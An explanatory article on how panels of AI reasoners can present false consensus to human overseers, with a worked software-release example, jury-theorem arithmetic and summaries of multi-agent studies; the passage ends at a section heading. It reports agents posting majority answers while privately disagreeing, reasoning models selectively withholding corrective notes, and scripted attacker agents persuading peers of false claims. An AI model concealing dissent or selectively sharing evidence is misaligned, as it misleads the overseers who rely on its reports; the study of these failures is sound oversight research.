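# How to show human decision makers that AI reasoners disagree

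## What goes wrong when several AI reasoners answer one question?

A panel of AI reasoners is a group of AI models, or of agents built on such models, that analyse the same question so that a person can act on the result. Researchers have built panels to diagnose patients and to grade the output of other models, and commercial tools now send one prompt to several models and show the replies side by side. Panels are appealing because one reasoner may catch what another missed. But the overseer, the person who has to decide or approve something, seldom has time to read several full analyses. A person or a program therefore summarises them, and the summary can make a panel that disagreed look united.

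The models here are large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce a fitting reply to the text they receive. An agent adds software that lets the model work in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the loop as planning a step, acting with the available tools, observing the outcome and repeating. It defines a multi-agent system as two or more agents that can affect what each other does or knows. Four agents that answer separately and never see each other's work are therefore a panel but not a multi-agent system. They would become one if they shared a group chat. A single agent design can also run as several copies ("instances") at once, each with its own working context, so a panel of four may be four different models or four instances of one model.

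### One panel, three reports

Take an invented case. A company is about to release a new version of a system that stores customer records, and it asks four AI reasoners for the chance that the new version contains a serious defect. The overseer should hold the release if that chance exceeds 25 percent, because a defect in service would cost about four times as much as a delay. The answers come back like this:

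| Reasoner | Chance of a serious defect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | The new version passed every automated test |
| B | 15% | It passed the tests, and similar releases rarely had serious defects |
| C | 18% | It passed the tests, though one component is new |
| D | 70% | The tests never interrupt the system while it saves a record, and the code that recovers from an interruption looks wrong |

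A synthesizer (the model or procedure that turns several analyses into one text) could report this in one line: "The panel finds a serious defect unlikely." The overseer would release, with no reason to suspect that one reasoner put the chance at 70 percent. The line is also imprecise about the majority's view. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets for American intelligence analysts, uses "unlikely" for anything from 20 to 45 percent, and her threshold falls inside that range.

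If the line instead read "Three of four reasoners see little risk," she would know that one reasoner disagrees, but not by how much or why. The line would be the same whether D had answered 26 percent or 99 percent. Three to one looks like a comfortable majority, so she would probably still release.

If she gets the table, she can see that A, B and C all rely on the same test results and that D's objection concerns something those tests don't cover. Her best move is then to have an engineer check the recovery code, which might take an afternoon, before she decides whether to release or hold. D may well be wrong, since language models do report faults in code that works. But she can find out, and the other two reports would not have prompted her to check.

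Nobody lied in any of these reports. A single merged number would not have fixed the shorter ones, because the mean of the four estimates (about 28 percent) is above her threshold and the median (16.5 percent) is below it. Printing everything would not solve the problem either, because real analyses run to many pages. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, also found that wide disagreement among AI advisers confused the people they advised, and that high agreement led people to follow wrong advice.

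### False consensus and how it arises

False consensus is an appearance of agreement that overstates how much the reasoners agree or how much independent support their agreement gives. The one-line report overstates how much they agree. If D had also stopped at the test results and answered 15 percent, all four would really agree, but their agreement would give little more support than one reading of the test results.

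This definition covers correct conclusions as well as wrong ones. Reid and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for agents that come to agree on and reinforce an incorrect conclusion. Their usage suits an engineer who audits a system against known answers, but the overseer has to decide before anyone knows the answer. She needs to know whether the reported agreement is as strong as it looks, and the one-line report misleads her about that even if the release goes well.

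False consensus can begin in conversation. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) gave groups of four agents a decision from fields such as financial compliance or hiring, with three options: proceed, block, or defer for review. Each agent first decided alone, then decided again after reading comments, supposedly from its peers, that hinted at a group leaning without stating any vote. Accuracy fell in all nine models tested, from 78 to 61 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 77 to 29 percent in the worst case, a small open model. The agents also misjudged each other, and Gemini 3.5 Flash was wrong 77 percent of the time when asked what most of its peers had privately decided. Psychologists call the human version pluralistic ignorance, in which people go along with a view they privately reject because they wrongly believe that the others hold it.

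The experimenters wrote those comments, so the numbers measure how easily agents give way, not how often real agents pressure each other into doing so. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring that pressure in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, where agents exchange answers over several rounds. They compared the answer each agent posted with the one it gave when told that nobody would see it. Agents did post the majority's answer while giving a different one in private, and the more they did so, the less the team gained from discussion. In the running case, D might read two optimistic messages about the test results and post 20 percent, even though it would answer differently in private.

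In the first of these experiments, Sheshanarayana and colleagues also showed the agents what the others had privately decided. This restored between 62 and 100 percent of the abandoned correct answers, depending on the model. Keeping a record of the first answers therefore makes it possible to recover much of the lost dissent.

Even when AI reasoners answer independently, averaging or summarising their answers can remove their disagreement. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) studied this with film reviews. For about 40 percent of the films, critics openly contradicted each other on at least one aspect, such as the script or the pacing. Some strong models, including GPT-5, wrote summaries that reflected these disagreements reasonably well, but smaller or differently trained models did much worse with the same set-up.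 The loss is therefore avoidable, but an overseer who receives only a fluent summary cannot tell whether the model that wrote it preserved the disagreement.

In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran an automated auditor over 14,400 cases from six medical multi-agent designs. In 5.1 percent of cases, a wrong consensus suppressed a correct minority view. The rate is presumably higher among panels that had a correct minority, since many had none, although the auditor erred mostly towards flagging too much, which would inflate the figure. In another 5.5 percent, the system neglected contradictions in the reasoning, for instance by writing up one agreed answer when the agents that chose it had given incompatible reasons. A vote count cannot reveal such contradictions. If A thought the new component harmless because it is never used,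 and C thought it harmless because it is used constantly and has never failed, their two low estimates would seem to support each other even though each agent's reason contradicts the other's.

Finally, reasoners can agree because they share an error, even when they answer separately and leave nothing out. Models learn from overlapping data by similar methods, and they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten AI judges made the same mistakes and calculated that the ten carried about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from three different providers were far more accurate than the rest, yet all three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. If four reasoners share an error that makes their estimates too low, even a complete table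 of those estimates and the reasons for them would mislead. The table would record the panel's answers accurately, but it would show no dissent.

These mechanisms can also work together. In experiments reported in *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), agents began with different evidence and positions, but after discussion their majority matched the underlying model's own answer in roughly 65 to 76 percent of cases. Some of that match is harmless, because the model's own answer is often sensible. The rest suggests that discussion among copies can lead back to the bias they started with. The final tally doesn't show how the agents reached it. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, the same vote may come from independent assessments or from one early, confident, incorrect message that spread through the group.

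### What false consensus is not

Psychologists use a similar name, the false consensus effect, for people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their view. In Ross, Greene and House's *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), students imagined that a supermarket had filmed them praising the shop and wanted to use the film in a commercial. Those who would have agreed guessed that 76 percent of their peers would too, while those who would have refused guessed that 57 percent would agree. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, cites a meta-analysis of 115 tests that found a moderate effect. This is a bias in how a person imagines other people. The overseer in the running case would be misled even if she had no view of her own, because the fault lies in the information that reached her.

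Sometimes the reasoners really do agree. Suppose D had examined the recovery code and found it sound, B had gone through the history of past releases, A had checked the tests, and all four had separately arrived at 10 to 18 percent for reasons that fit together. A one-line report would then serve the overseer well, but she cannot recognise this case from the answers alone. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, note that a unanimous panel looks the same whether every adviser is right or every adviser is wrong.

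### Combining answers and disclosing them

Whoever builds a panel of AI reasoners makes two decisions that are easy to confuse: how to combine the answers and what to show the person who relies on them. Sasahara and colleagues separate the two with a simple model in which independent advisers answer a yes-or-no question and each is right with the same probability. By Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), if this probability is above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the panel grows. The advisers also become more likely to split visibly. With twenty advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999 percent of the time, but at least two advisers give each answer on 61 percent of questions. Small panels also split often in this model. Four advisers who are each right 80 percent of the time disagree on 59 percent of questions.

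An overseer who treats every split as an alarm will therefore get constant alarms, many of them from panels whose majority is right. That is not a reason to hide the split, because its size is evidence of how likely the majority is to be right. If fourteen advisers are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority is right 93.8 percent of the time overall, but only 84.5 percent of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. Real reasoners are neither independent nor equally good, so these figures are a baseline and not a forecast. Even so, the company can combine the answers without hiding the disagreement. It could log the median of the four estimates for its statistics and still show the overseer D's reason. Similarly, Sasahara and colleagues would keep a minority answer's warning visible, even beside a reconciled answer, when it identifies a potentially serious risk.

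In practice, a single instruction to "summarise the panel's view" often leaves both decisions to a model. The model then decides what the collective position is while choosing its words, and nobody can inspect that step. Aghaebe and colleagues separate the two decisions by computing the merged opinion with an explicit rule and using the language model only to phrase it. With this separation, weaker models came close to stronger ones in how well their summaries reflected disagreement.

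### Why intelligence analysis is a useful precedent

Intelligence agencies have faced this problem for decades. Many analysts study an uncertain question, and one busy official has to act on the result without waiting for certainty. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) asks analysts for two things that are in tension: to give a "clear main analytic message up front", and to bring significant differences in judgment, such as those between two agencies, to the reader's attention. It also separates likelihood (how probable an event is) from confidence (how solid the basis for that judgment is), and forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence. The agencies' record includes public failures, most famously the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, and attempts to fix what went wrong.

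The comparison with intelligence agencies is weakest on repetition, because AI reasoners cost little to rerun and no agency can have its analysts start afresh a thousand times. To learn how much the choice of analyst affects a result, researchers once recruited 29 human teams to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players; 20 teams found significant evidence of bias and 9 did not. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave that dataset and two others to AI analysts and collected 4,946 complete analyses, about two thirds of which passed an audit. These also reached opposite conclusions from the same data. Within a morning, the overseer in the running case can run D ten more times to see whether 70 percent was a fluke, or send A back to read the recovery code.

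Rerunning AI reasoners takes little effort, so a person can shop for an answer. Bertran and colleagues found that the share of analyses supporting a hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between AI analysts told the hypothesis was implausible and those encouraged to look for support. A manager who wants the release to go ahead could rerun the panel and reword the prompt until the panel agrees, then report only the last run.

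Copies of a model also lack the independence that makes a second human opinion valuable. Human analysts share schools, sources and office moods, but Reid and colleagues see no parallel in a human workforce to one flaw replicated identically across every instance of an agent. Using different models is better, though their training data may overlap, and nobody outside the companies can check how much. If ten reruns of D all give about 70 percent, the overseer has learned that this model reliably gives that answer to that prompt, but the engineer still has to check whether the recovery code is broken.

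## How much does agreement among AI reasoners prove?

An overseer who hears the same answer from three of four AI reasoners would like to know how much more certain she should be than if she had asked only one. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes an ideal panel whose members are independent and all have the same probability p, above one half, of being right. For such a panel, the difference in certainty can be calculated exactly, which gives a benchmark for panels of real models.

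### What a vote margin is worth

Suppose h advisers say yes and k say no. If yes is correct, then h advisers were right and k were wrong, and the chance of those votes is p^h × (1 − p)^k. If no is correct, the chance is (1 − p)^h × p^k. Dividing one chance by the other cancels everything except the margin, m = h − k. So if yes and no seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are

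(p / (1 − p))^m

With p = 0.7, each vote in the majority's margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 7/3. An 8 to 6 split has a margin of two, so the odds are (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which is the 84.5 percent mentioned earlier. The fourteen advisers' overall figure of 93.8 percent is higher because it averages over every split the panel might produce, and most are more lopsided than 8 to 6.

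In the running case, an estimate above the overseer's 25 percent threshold counts as a vote for "defect" and one below it as a vote for "safe". The vote is then 3 to 1 for "safe", again a margin of two. If p is 0.7, the chance of a serious defect is 15.5 percent, so she should release. D's objection would also be unsurprising. Four ideal advisers of this quality split 3 to 1 on 49 percent of questions, and the dissenter is right in 15.5 percent of those cases.

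That result depends on the odds before the vote. In *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, List (2004) derived the formula from Bayes's theorem and showed that Condorcet's version assumes, without stating it, that those odds are even. If they are not, one has to multiply by the actual starting odds. If seven in ten comparable releases had contained a serious defect, the same 3 to 1 vote would leave a 30 percent chance of one, and the overseer should hold the release.

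List also showed that, since only the margin counts, a jury that votes 507 to 493 (margin 14) gives better evidence than one that votes 12 to 0. Most people find this hard to believe, and one good reason is that nobody knows p. A vote of 507 to 493 suggests that the jurors are hardly better than chance, so a margin of 14 means very little. Romeijn and Atkinson showed in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence* that when the jurors' competence is uncertain and the vote supplies evidence about it, the size of the jury matters as well as the margin.

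Reasoners may also be better at recognising one answer than the other. Suppose each of the four catches 60 percent of serious defects and correctly clears 90 percent of sound releases. A "defect" vote is then six times as likely for a defective release as for a sound one (60 against 10 percent), while a "safe" vote is only 2.25 times as likely for a sound release as for a defective one (90 against 40 percent). Three "safe" votes and one "defect" vote give odds of 2.25³/6, or 1.9 to 1, in favour of safety. If defective and sound releases seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of a defect is now 34.5 percent, which is above the threshold. If the reasoners were instead right 75 percent of the time for both kinds of release, the same votes would leave a 10 percent chance. Something like the first case seems realistic for software reviews, because a reviewer who never looked at the recovery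 code will say "safe" by default.

### Why good panels still split

Sasahara and colleagues have a formula for how often an ideal panel looks divided. They count it as visibly split when each answer gets at least two votes. (D's lone objection would not qualify. They chose two because a single stray vote may be one adviser's slip.) Writing q for 1 − p, the chance of a visible split among K advisers, for K of four or more, is

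1 − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p) − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q)

The first subtracted term is the chance that at most one adviser is wrong, and the other is the chance that at most one is right. Both shrink towards zero as the panel grows, because a large group of fallible advisers almost never makes fewer than two mistakes on a question. The share of correct votes settles close to p. A large panel with p = 0.7 splits roughly 70 to 30, so the disagreement is obvious even though the majority is very reliable.

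How quickly a visible split becomes nearly certain, compared with a correct majority, depends on p. The chance of near-unanimity shrinks roughly like p^K, and the chance of a wrong majority roughly like (2√(pq))^K. These rates are equal when p = 4q, or p = 0.8. Below 0.8, a visible split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority. With p = 0.6, this first happens at six advisers (73 percent for a split, 68 percent for a correct majority), and with p = 0.7, at fourteen (95 and 94 percent). When p is 0.8 or higher, a split never becomes more likely than a correct majority.

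A panel can be split and still be right, so this crossing isn't the point where a panel becomes unreliable. Fourteen advisers with p = 0.7 are split and right on 89 percent of questions, and adding more would make their majority even more accurate. Sasahara and colleagues offer the crossing as a guide to choosing panel sizes for experiments on displaying disagreement, but even that use depends on all questions being equally difficult. If half the questions are near coin tosses (p = 0.51) and half are fairly easy (p = 0.89), the average accuracy is still 0.7, but with fourteen advisers a correct majority is again more likely than a split.

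The analysis contains no human data. The authors hypothesize that people find wider splits harder to deal with, but they leave that for others to test.

### When reasoners share their mistakes

Reasoners who never see each other's work might seem independent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls this inference a tempting mistake. A secret ballot prevents voters from influencing each other. It does nothing about the evidence, concepts and methods that they share, and these push their answers in the same direction. A, B and C never exchanged a word, but all three read the same test results. (Discussion between reasoners would add a further source of dependence.)

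Shared evidence also limits how accurate a majority can be, however many reasoners there are. If the test results are misleading on one release in twenty, a thousand reasoners who all rely on them will have a correct majority on at most 95 percent of releases. Adding reasoners helps to average out careless readings of the test results, but cannot make the results more accurate.

Statisticians who design surveys have long had a way to express this kind of loss. When someone averages n independent measurements, the variance of the average is 1/n of a single measurement's variance. If every pair of measurements has correlation r, the variance only falls to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of it. Turning that fraction upside down gives the number of independent measurements that would do equally well:

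effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For a panel, r is the average correlation between two reasoners' errors. It is 0 when a mistake by one doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong, and 1 when they always fail on the same questions. Nine reasoners with r = 0.4 count as 9/4.2, or about 2.1, votes. No matter how many more the company adds, the total can't exceed 1/r, which is 2.5. Halving r to 0.2 would help more, because nine reasoners would then count as about 3.5 votes.

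The number summarizes how much noise remains in an average, and nobody should use it in the margin formula as if it were a count of real voters. Two panels with the same r can behave differently, depending on whether errors cluster in pairs or affect all members at once.

### How correlated current models are

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between AI models' errors. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. The average correlation between two models was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas nine independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to all be wrong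 on fewer than one.

The majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of sentence pairs, barely better than the best single model at 71.8 percent. In a simulation, independent judges with the same strengths and weaknesses reached about 94 percent. On a second set of sentence pairs, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. But an overseer cannot simply switch to the best model, because identifying it requires questions with known answers.

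Agreement was still informative. When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.1 percent when at least one differed. But their unanimous answers were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, while unanimous answers from independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. Someone who treats nine matching answers as nine independent confirmations therefore underestimates the risk of error several hundredfold.

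Several obvious remedies did little. Choosing models from different developers only lowered the average correlation to 0.389, from about 0.44 for two models from the same developer, and the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the prompt changed nothing, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Stable methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and an ideal panel of independent models, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights.

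When a sentence pair is ambiguous, the crowd's majority may be a poor stand-in for the truth, and nine models that all depart from it may share a defensible reading rather than a mistake. As a partial check, on the 179 pairs in Kohli's data where at least 80 percent of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were worth 2.67 votes, so ambiguity explains some of the correlation but not most of it. The task is a more serious limit, because labelling sentence pairs is very different from reviewing recovery code, and Kohli notes that correlations there may differ. Hossain and colleagues estimate that ten judges are worth about 3.5 votes, which also suggests that the figure varies with the panel and the task.

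Models can also fail together just because a question is hard. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, accounted for difficulty more thoroughly, using 18 models from six families. For each pair of models, they estimated each question's difficulty from the other sixteen models' results, calculated how often the pair should fail together at that difficulty, and measured how many more joint failures occurred. They gave more weight to easy questions, where a joint failure is more surprising. They also checked whether two models picked the same wrong option more often than its general appeal would explain. They found significant excesses both within and between families, including among newer models such as GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

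Kuai and colleagues then had three models judge the others' answers to questions on different subjects. The more failures a judge shared with a model, the less reliable its approval of that model's answers was (a rank correlation of about 0.5, and about 0.45 on mathematics problems). So if the company has another model check A's analysis, the checker may well miss errors it would have made itself. Weighting the judges to allow for shared failures raised the accuracy of their combined verdict from 84.7 to 88.2 percent. Weighting them by accuracy alone raised it to 88.1 percent, so nearly all of the gain came from giving more weight to the more accurate judges.

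Models can disagree often and still share many errors. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models' answers on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions and found that models with similar scores often disagreed. Even among the top models, each right more than 60 percent of the time, pairs of models gave different answers to 16 to 38 percent of the questions in the larger set. But two independent models that were each right 70 percent of the time would disagree on at least 42 percent of questions.

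Yang and Wang's reanalysis of an education trial shows both things. The trial tested a literacy programme by having people score pupils' essays, and the estimated benefit was 0.44 on a standard scale. When Yang and Wang had eight models score the same essays, the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The choice of model could nearly double the result, but all eight estimates were below the human one. Human scorers make mistakes too, but someone who saw only the models' estimates would naturally have assumed that the true value lay between 0.19 and 0.35.

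### When unanimity becomes suspicious

Further agreement should sometimes lower confidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this "paradox of unanimity" with an imaginary Roman pot made in either Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for British clay is wrong 30 percent of the time, so the archaeologist repeats it. But one pot in a hundred comes from a workshop that added the element the test detects to its clay, and its pots test positive 90 percent of the time wherever they were made. The chance that the pot is British is 70 percent after one positive result and peaks at 95 percent after five in a row. It falls to 90 percent after ten and 62 percent after twenty. A test that errs so often should have produced a few negatives by then, so their absence suggests that the pot came from the workshop that altered its clay.

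The same arithmetic applies to witnesses who pick a suspect out of a line-up. Gunn and colleagues used error rates from experiments to calculate that if one line-up in a hundred is biased against the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95 percent certain. If only one in ten thousand is biased, ten witnesses who agree are still weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues also cite the Talmud, which records that the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, freed a defendant if all the judges found him guilty.

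For AI reasoners, the equivalent of the odd workshop is a blind spot that they all share. Suppose that D had also said "safe", that each reasoner is right 70 percent of the time, and that "safe" and "defect" seemed equally likely at first. If their errors are independent, four "safe" votes leave a 3 percent chance of a defect. If a shared blind spot also makes every reasoner say "safe" on one release in twenty, whether or not there is a defect, that chance rises to 17 percent. With twenty unanimous reasoners, it would be almost 50 percent. Twenty independent reasoners with the same accuracy would all be right on fewer than one question in a thousand, so the blind spot would be a much more likely explanation for their agreement.

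In practice, unanimity is still usually a good sign. Kohli's nine judges were right far more often when they agreed than when they split, as one would expect if many of the questions they agreed on were easy. The paradox matters most to a company that tries to become more certain by rerunning the same prompt. If the prompt leaves out the recovery code, a hundred reruns that all return "safe" are no better evidence than ten.

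### Why people count the same evidence twice

Overseers could in principle allow for all this, but Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many people don't, even when they know exactly how the information they receive overlaps. Their subjects earned money by estimating an unknown number. Four computers each produced an independent, unbiased guess at it. The subjects saw computer A's guess directly, but they learned about the other three guesses only through intermediaries, each of whom reported the average of A's guess and one other.

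Enke and Zimmermann give an example in which the four guesses were 12, 9, 10 and 0. The subjects saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Since they knew the rule, they could undo the averaging, recover the original guesses and arrive at the best estimate, 7.75. Taking the four reports at face value gives about 9.9, because A's guess enters every one of them. (The true number was 10, so in this round the mistake happened to help. Over many rounds it made estimates swing too far towards whatever A had guessed.)

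The median subject scored 0.68 on a scale where 0 means full correction for the overlap and 1 means none. In a control group that saw the four guesses separately, the median was 0.05. Tripling the payments made no difference, but simplifying the task lowered the median to zero. Enke and Zimmermann also found that roughly one in six subjects corrected almost perfectly, while most of the rest hardly corrected at all.

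The overseer is in a similar position, because all three low estimates use the same test results, which play the role of computer A. Her task is harder than the one in the experiment because nobody gives her a rule for removing the overlap. Still, the result for the simplified task suggests that people can handle shared evidence when its structure is plain enough. The subjects were combining numbers from computers, though, and how people treat a unanimous panel of AI advisers is a separate question that other experiments have studied.

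### What too little dissent can reveal

If shared errors make panels agree too much, a shortage of disagreement might reveal them. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortage a "dissent deficit". A company can check for one by estimating its reasoners' accuracy from questions with known answers, calculating how often an independent panel with that accuracy would split, and comparing this with how often its own panel does. Fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time split visibly on 95 percent of questions. In the paper's simulations, a mild correlation reduced this to about 82 percent and a stronger one to 63 percent. Unanimous wrong answers rose from one question in twenty million to one in 2,000 with the mild correlation and one in 66 with the stronger one.

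But advisers can split less often than expected even when their errors are independent. Fourteen fully independent advisers would split on 73 percent of the mixture of near coin tosses and easy questions described earlier, and anyone who expected 95 percent would wrongly conclude that their errors were correlated. Unequal accuracy among advisers can lead to the same wrong conclusion.

A normal amount of dissent doesn't prove that a panel's votes are independent. Sasahara and colleagues construct a panel of four whose votes are clearly correlated but which splits two against two on 40 percent of questions, compared with 26 percent for an independent panel of the same accuracy. The split rate also doesn't show how accurate the advisers are, because advisers who are right 30 percent of the time split exactly as often as advisers who are right 70 percent of the time. This matters even for reruns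 of a single model, which can be independent. If the model gets a particular question wrong more often than right, each extra rerun makes the majority more likely to be wrong, and the pattern of votes doesn't reveal the problem.

A company cannot detect a deficit from a single vote, such as the one on the current release. Even with records of forty past releases, it would learn little, because chance alone typically moves a split rate of 26 percent by about 7 percentage points in a sample of that size. It would also need to know which of those releases turned out to be defective to estimate the reasoners' accuracy. If it knew that, it could skip the split rate and calculate the correlation between the reasoners' errors directly, as Kohli did, although in Kohli's data the resulting number of effective votes took about 200 questions to stabilize.

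## How does dissent disappear before it reaches the reader?

D's 70 percent may have a long way to travel. The four reasoners might discuss the release for a few rounds and then vote, after which a synthesizer writes a report and somebody shortens that report for a meeting. The objection can drop out at each of these steps. (Reasoners can also be wrong together without any of them, through errors they shared from the start.)

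But dissent should sometimes disappear. If A had tested the system by interrupting it in the middle of a save, and every record had survived, D should have come down to about 15 percent. Anyone who wants to protect dissent therefore has to distinguish a reasoner that found a good reason to change its answer from one that merely went along with the others, which is difficult even with the whole conversation available.

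### Asking agents in private

Mansuri and colleagues built a task that a team can usually solve only by talking. Five agents form a hiring panel that chooses between two candidates, and the better candidate is the one with more positive findings. A briefing that everyone reads lists three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Each agent also has private notes. With an ordinary agent's notes added, the weaker candidate still leads by four to three, but an "informed" agent's notes put the stronger one ahead by five to four. Zero to three of the five agents are informed. All five first answer alone. Then, in each of three rounds, they post a recommendation and may reveal one note. The researchers collected each agent's private answer in a separate call. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and adapted three existing benchmarks by splitting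 the clues among the agents in the same way.

They describe a team by three rates. The withholding rate, c, is how often an agent whose own answer differs from the visible majority's posts the majority's answer. The internalization rate, a, is how often an agent that does this also adopts the majority's answer in private. The net correction rate, γ, measures how much more readily open disagreement moves agents towards the right answer than away from it. Now suppose that almost everyone is wrong. The few who are right win converts at a rate of (1 − c)γ, by speaking up, and lose members at a rate of ca, by giving in and coming to accept what they posted. Their number grows only if the first rate is larger, so c has to stay below a critical value:

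c* = γ / (γ + a)

If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, a wrong team can recover as long as agents withhold less than 55 percent of the time. If a is 0.9, the limit falls to 40 percent. If agents never came to accept what they posted, a would be zero, and the team could recover at any rate of withholding below 100 percent.

On three of the four benchmarks, teams gained less from discussion the further their withholding rate exceeded their own critical value. Agents withheld least when told that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement", and most when told that the team valued cohesion. To check that withholding causes the loss, the experimenters controlled what four of the models posted. Replacing every post with the visible majority's answer nearly eliminated the gain from discussion. Replacing every post with the agent's private answer improved only GPT-4o mini's results, because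 the other three models were already posting their private answers.

The "withholding" count covers every round in which an agent posted the majority's answer after privately favouring another one in the previous round, even if its private answer had also changed by then. In reasoning models (those that work through a problem in writing before they answer), it usually had, so those agents look persuaded. The notes shared with the team did mostly support the majority. But reasoning models tended to reveal the notes that backed their own choice and keep back the ones that would have corrected the team, so the agents were persuaded by a biased sample. Switching reasoning off, or down to the lowest setting, increased the gain from discussion in all six models where the experimenters tried it.

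A private answer is also only another output from the same model, and Mansuri and colleagues don't claim that it is what the model believes. The answer also depends on how one asks. When a single reply had to contain both the public and the private answer, rounds that would otherwise have counted as internalized counted as withheld.

### Reading the model's internal states

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, look for disagreement without asking the agent about it. They use questions with a hidden middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. An agent that answers "Madrid" has to work out "Spain" on the way, but nobody in the conversation writes "Spain". After the agent has answered correctly alone, three scripted peers all give the same wrong answer, such as "Rome". As the agent begins its second answer, they translate its internal activations (the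 numbers that the network computes on the way to its next word) into words and check whether "Spain" is among the 100 words or word fragments that the activations point to most strongly, out of more than 128,000. The score is the share of cases where it is, minus the share for an unrelated country, so zero means no trace of the original step.

They did this with four open models, mostly small ones. In a second version, they hid the agent's own first answer from it.

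| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Score of those who gave in, visible | Score of those who gave in, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

So agents that gave the peers' answer often still represented the middle step that leads to their own. (Capitals turned out to be a poor example, since agents of three of the models never gave in on them. The results rest mostly on questions such as the country of a person's birth city.)

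This doesn't show that the agents privately disagreed. A model that reads the question may well compute "Spain" in passing, whatever it then writes, and the step also appeared in agents that had never given a first answer. Ni and Zou accept this and speak of a represented premise, not a belief. Their better evidence comes from strengthening the internal signal for the original step. The smaller Qwen model then returned to its original answer in up to 41 percent of cases and the larger one in 19 percent, compared with 8 and 9 percent for an unrelated signal. The intervention had no effect in Gemma or Llama. A low score is even weaker evidence than a high one. When a coordinator ordered the agents to report a given answer, the score fell almost to zero in three of the four models, although nobody had tried to persuade the agents.

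When copies of each model debated freely, their most common stated answer after one round was slightly more accurate, for every model, than the most common answer read from their activations. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which only the developer has for most commercial models.

### Changing in private, hedging in public

Both studies look for agents that agree in public but disagree in private. *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. Ten agents spent 16 rounds discussing a factual question, such as who wrote *The Kraken Wakes*. Up to three of them were attackers that kept asserting the same false answer. After every round, the experimenters privately asked each ordinary agent for its answer, and a judge model labelled the agent's public message as endorsing, rejecting, hedging on or ignoring the false claim. The experiments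 used six models and three sets of questions.

Without an attacker, 0.6 percent of ordinary agents ended on the false answer. One attacker raised this to 44.8 percent, and three to 60.5 percent. Nine agents facing one attacker did only slightly better than a lone agent facing one, so a large group gave little protection. With three attackers present, agents gave the false answer in private in 51.6 percent of the turns after they had heard it, but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7 percent. Most of the time they hedged or talked about something else. Someone reading the transcript would therefore think the group was still resisting. Agents that kept the right answer openly rejected the false claim in only 61.9 percent of their turns.

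An agent asked in private might give the false answer merely to report what the group had said. So the experimenters returned to the same points in the saved conversations and asked for the agent's own view. Of the false answers, 86.4 percent stayed false, which rules out mere reporting as the explanation. But every private question included the last five rounds of conversation, and that conversation was all the attackers had changed. Before the discussion, only 0.2 percent of agents gave the false answer, and a fresh copy of the same model would presumably give it just as rarely. The agent had changed its mind only in the sense that it now gave the false answer when shown this conversation.

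A company's own panel normally has no attackers, so the rates don't apply to it, though a poisoned document that one agent keeps citing could have the same effect. Huang and colleagues point out that psychologists have found a similar contrast in people. Majorities mostly produce public agreement, while persistent minorities change private judgment more than public behaviour.

### When a change of answer is a correction

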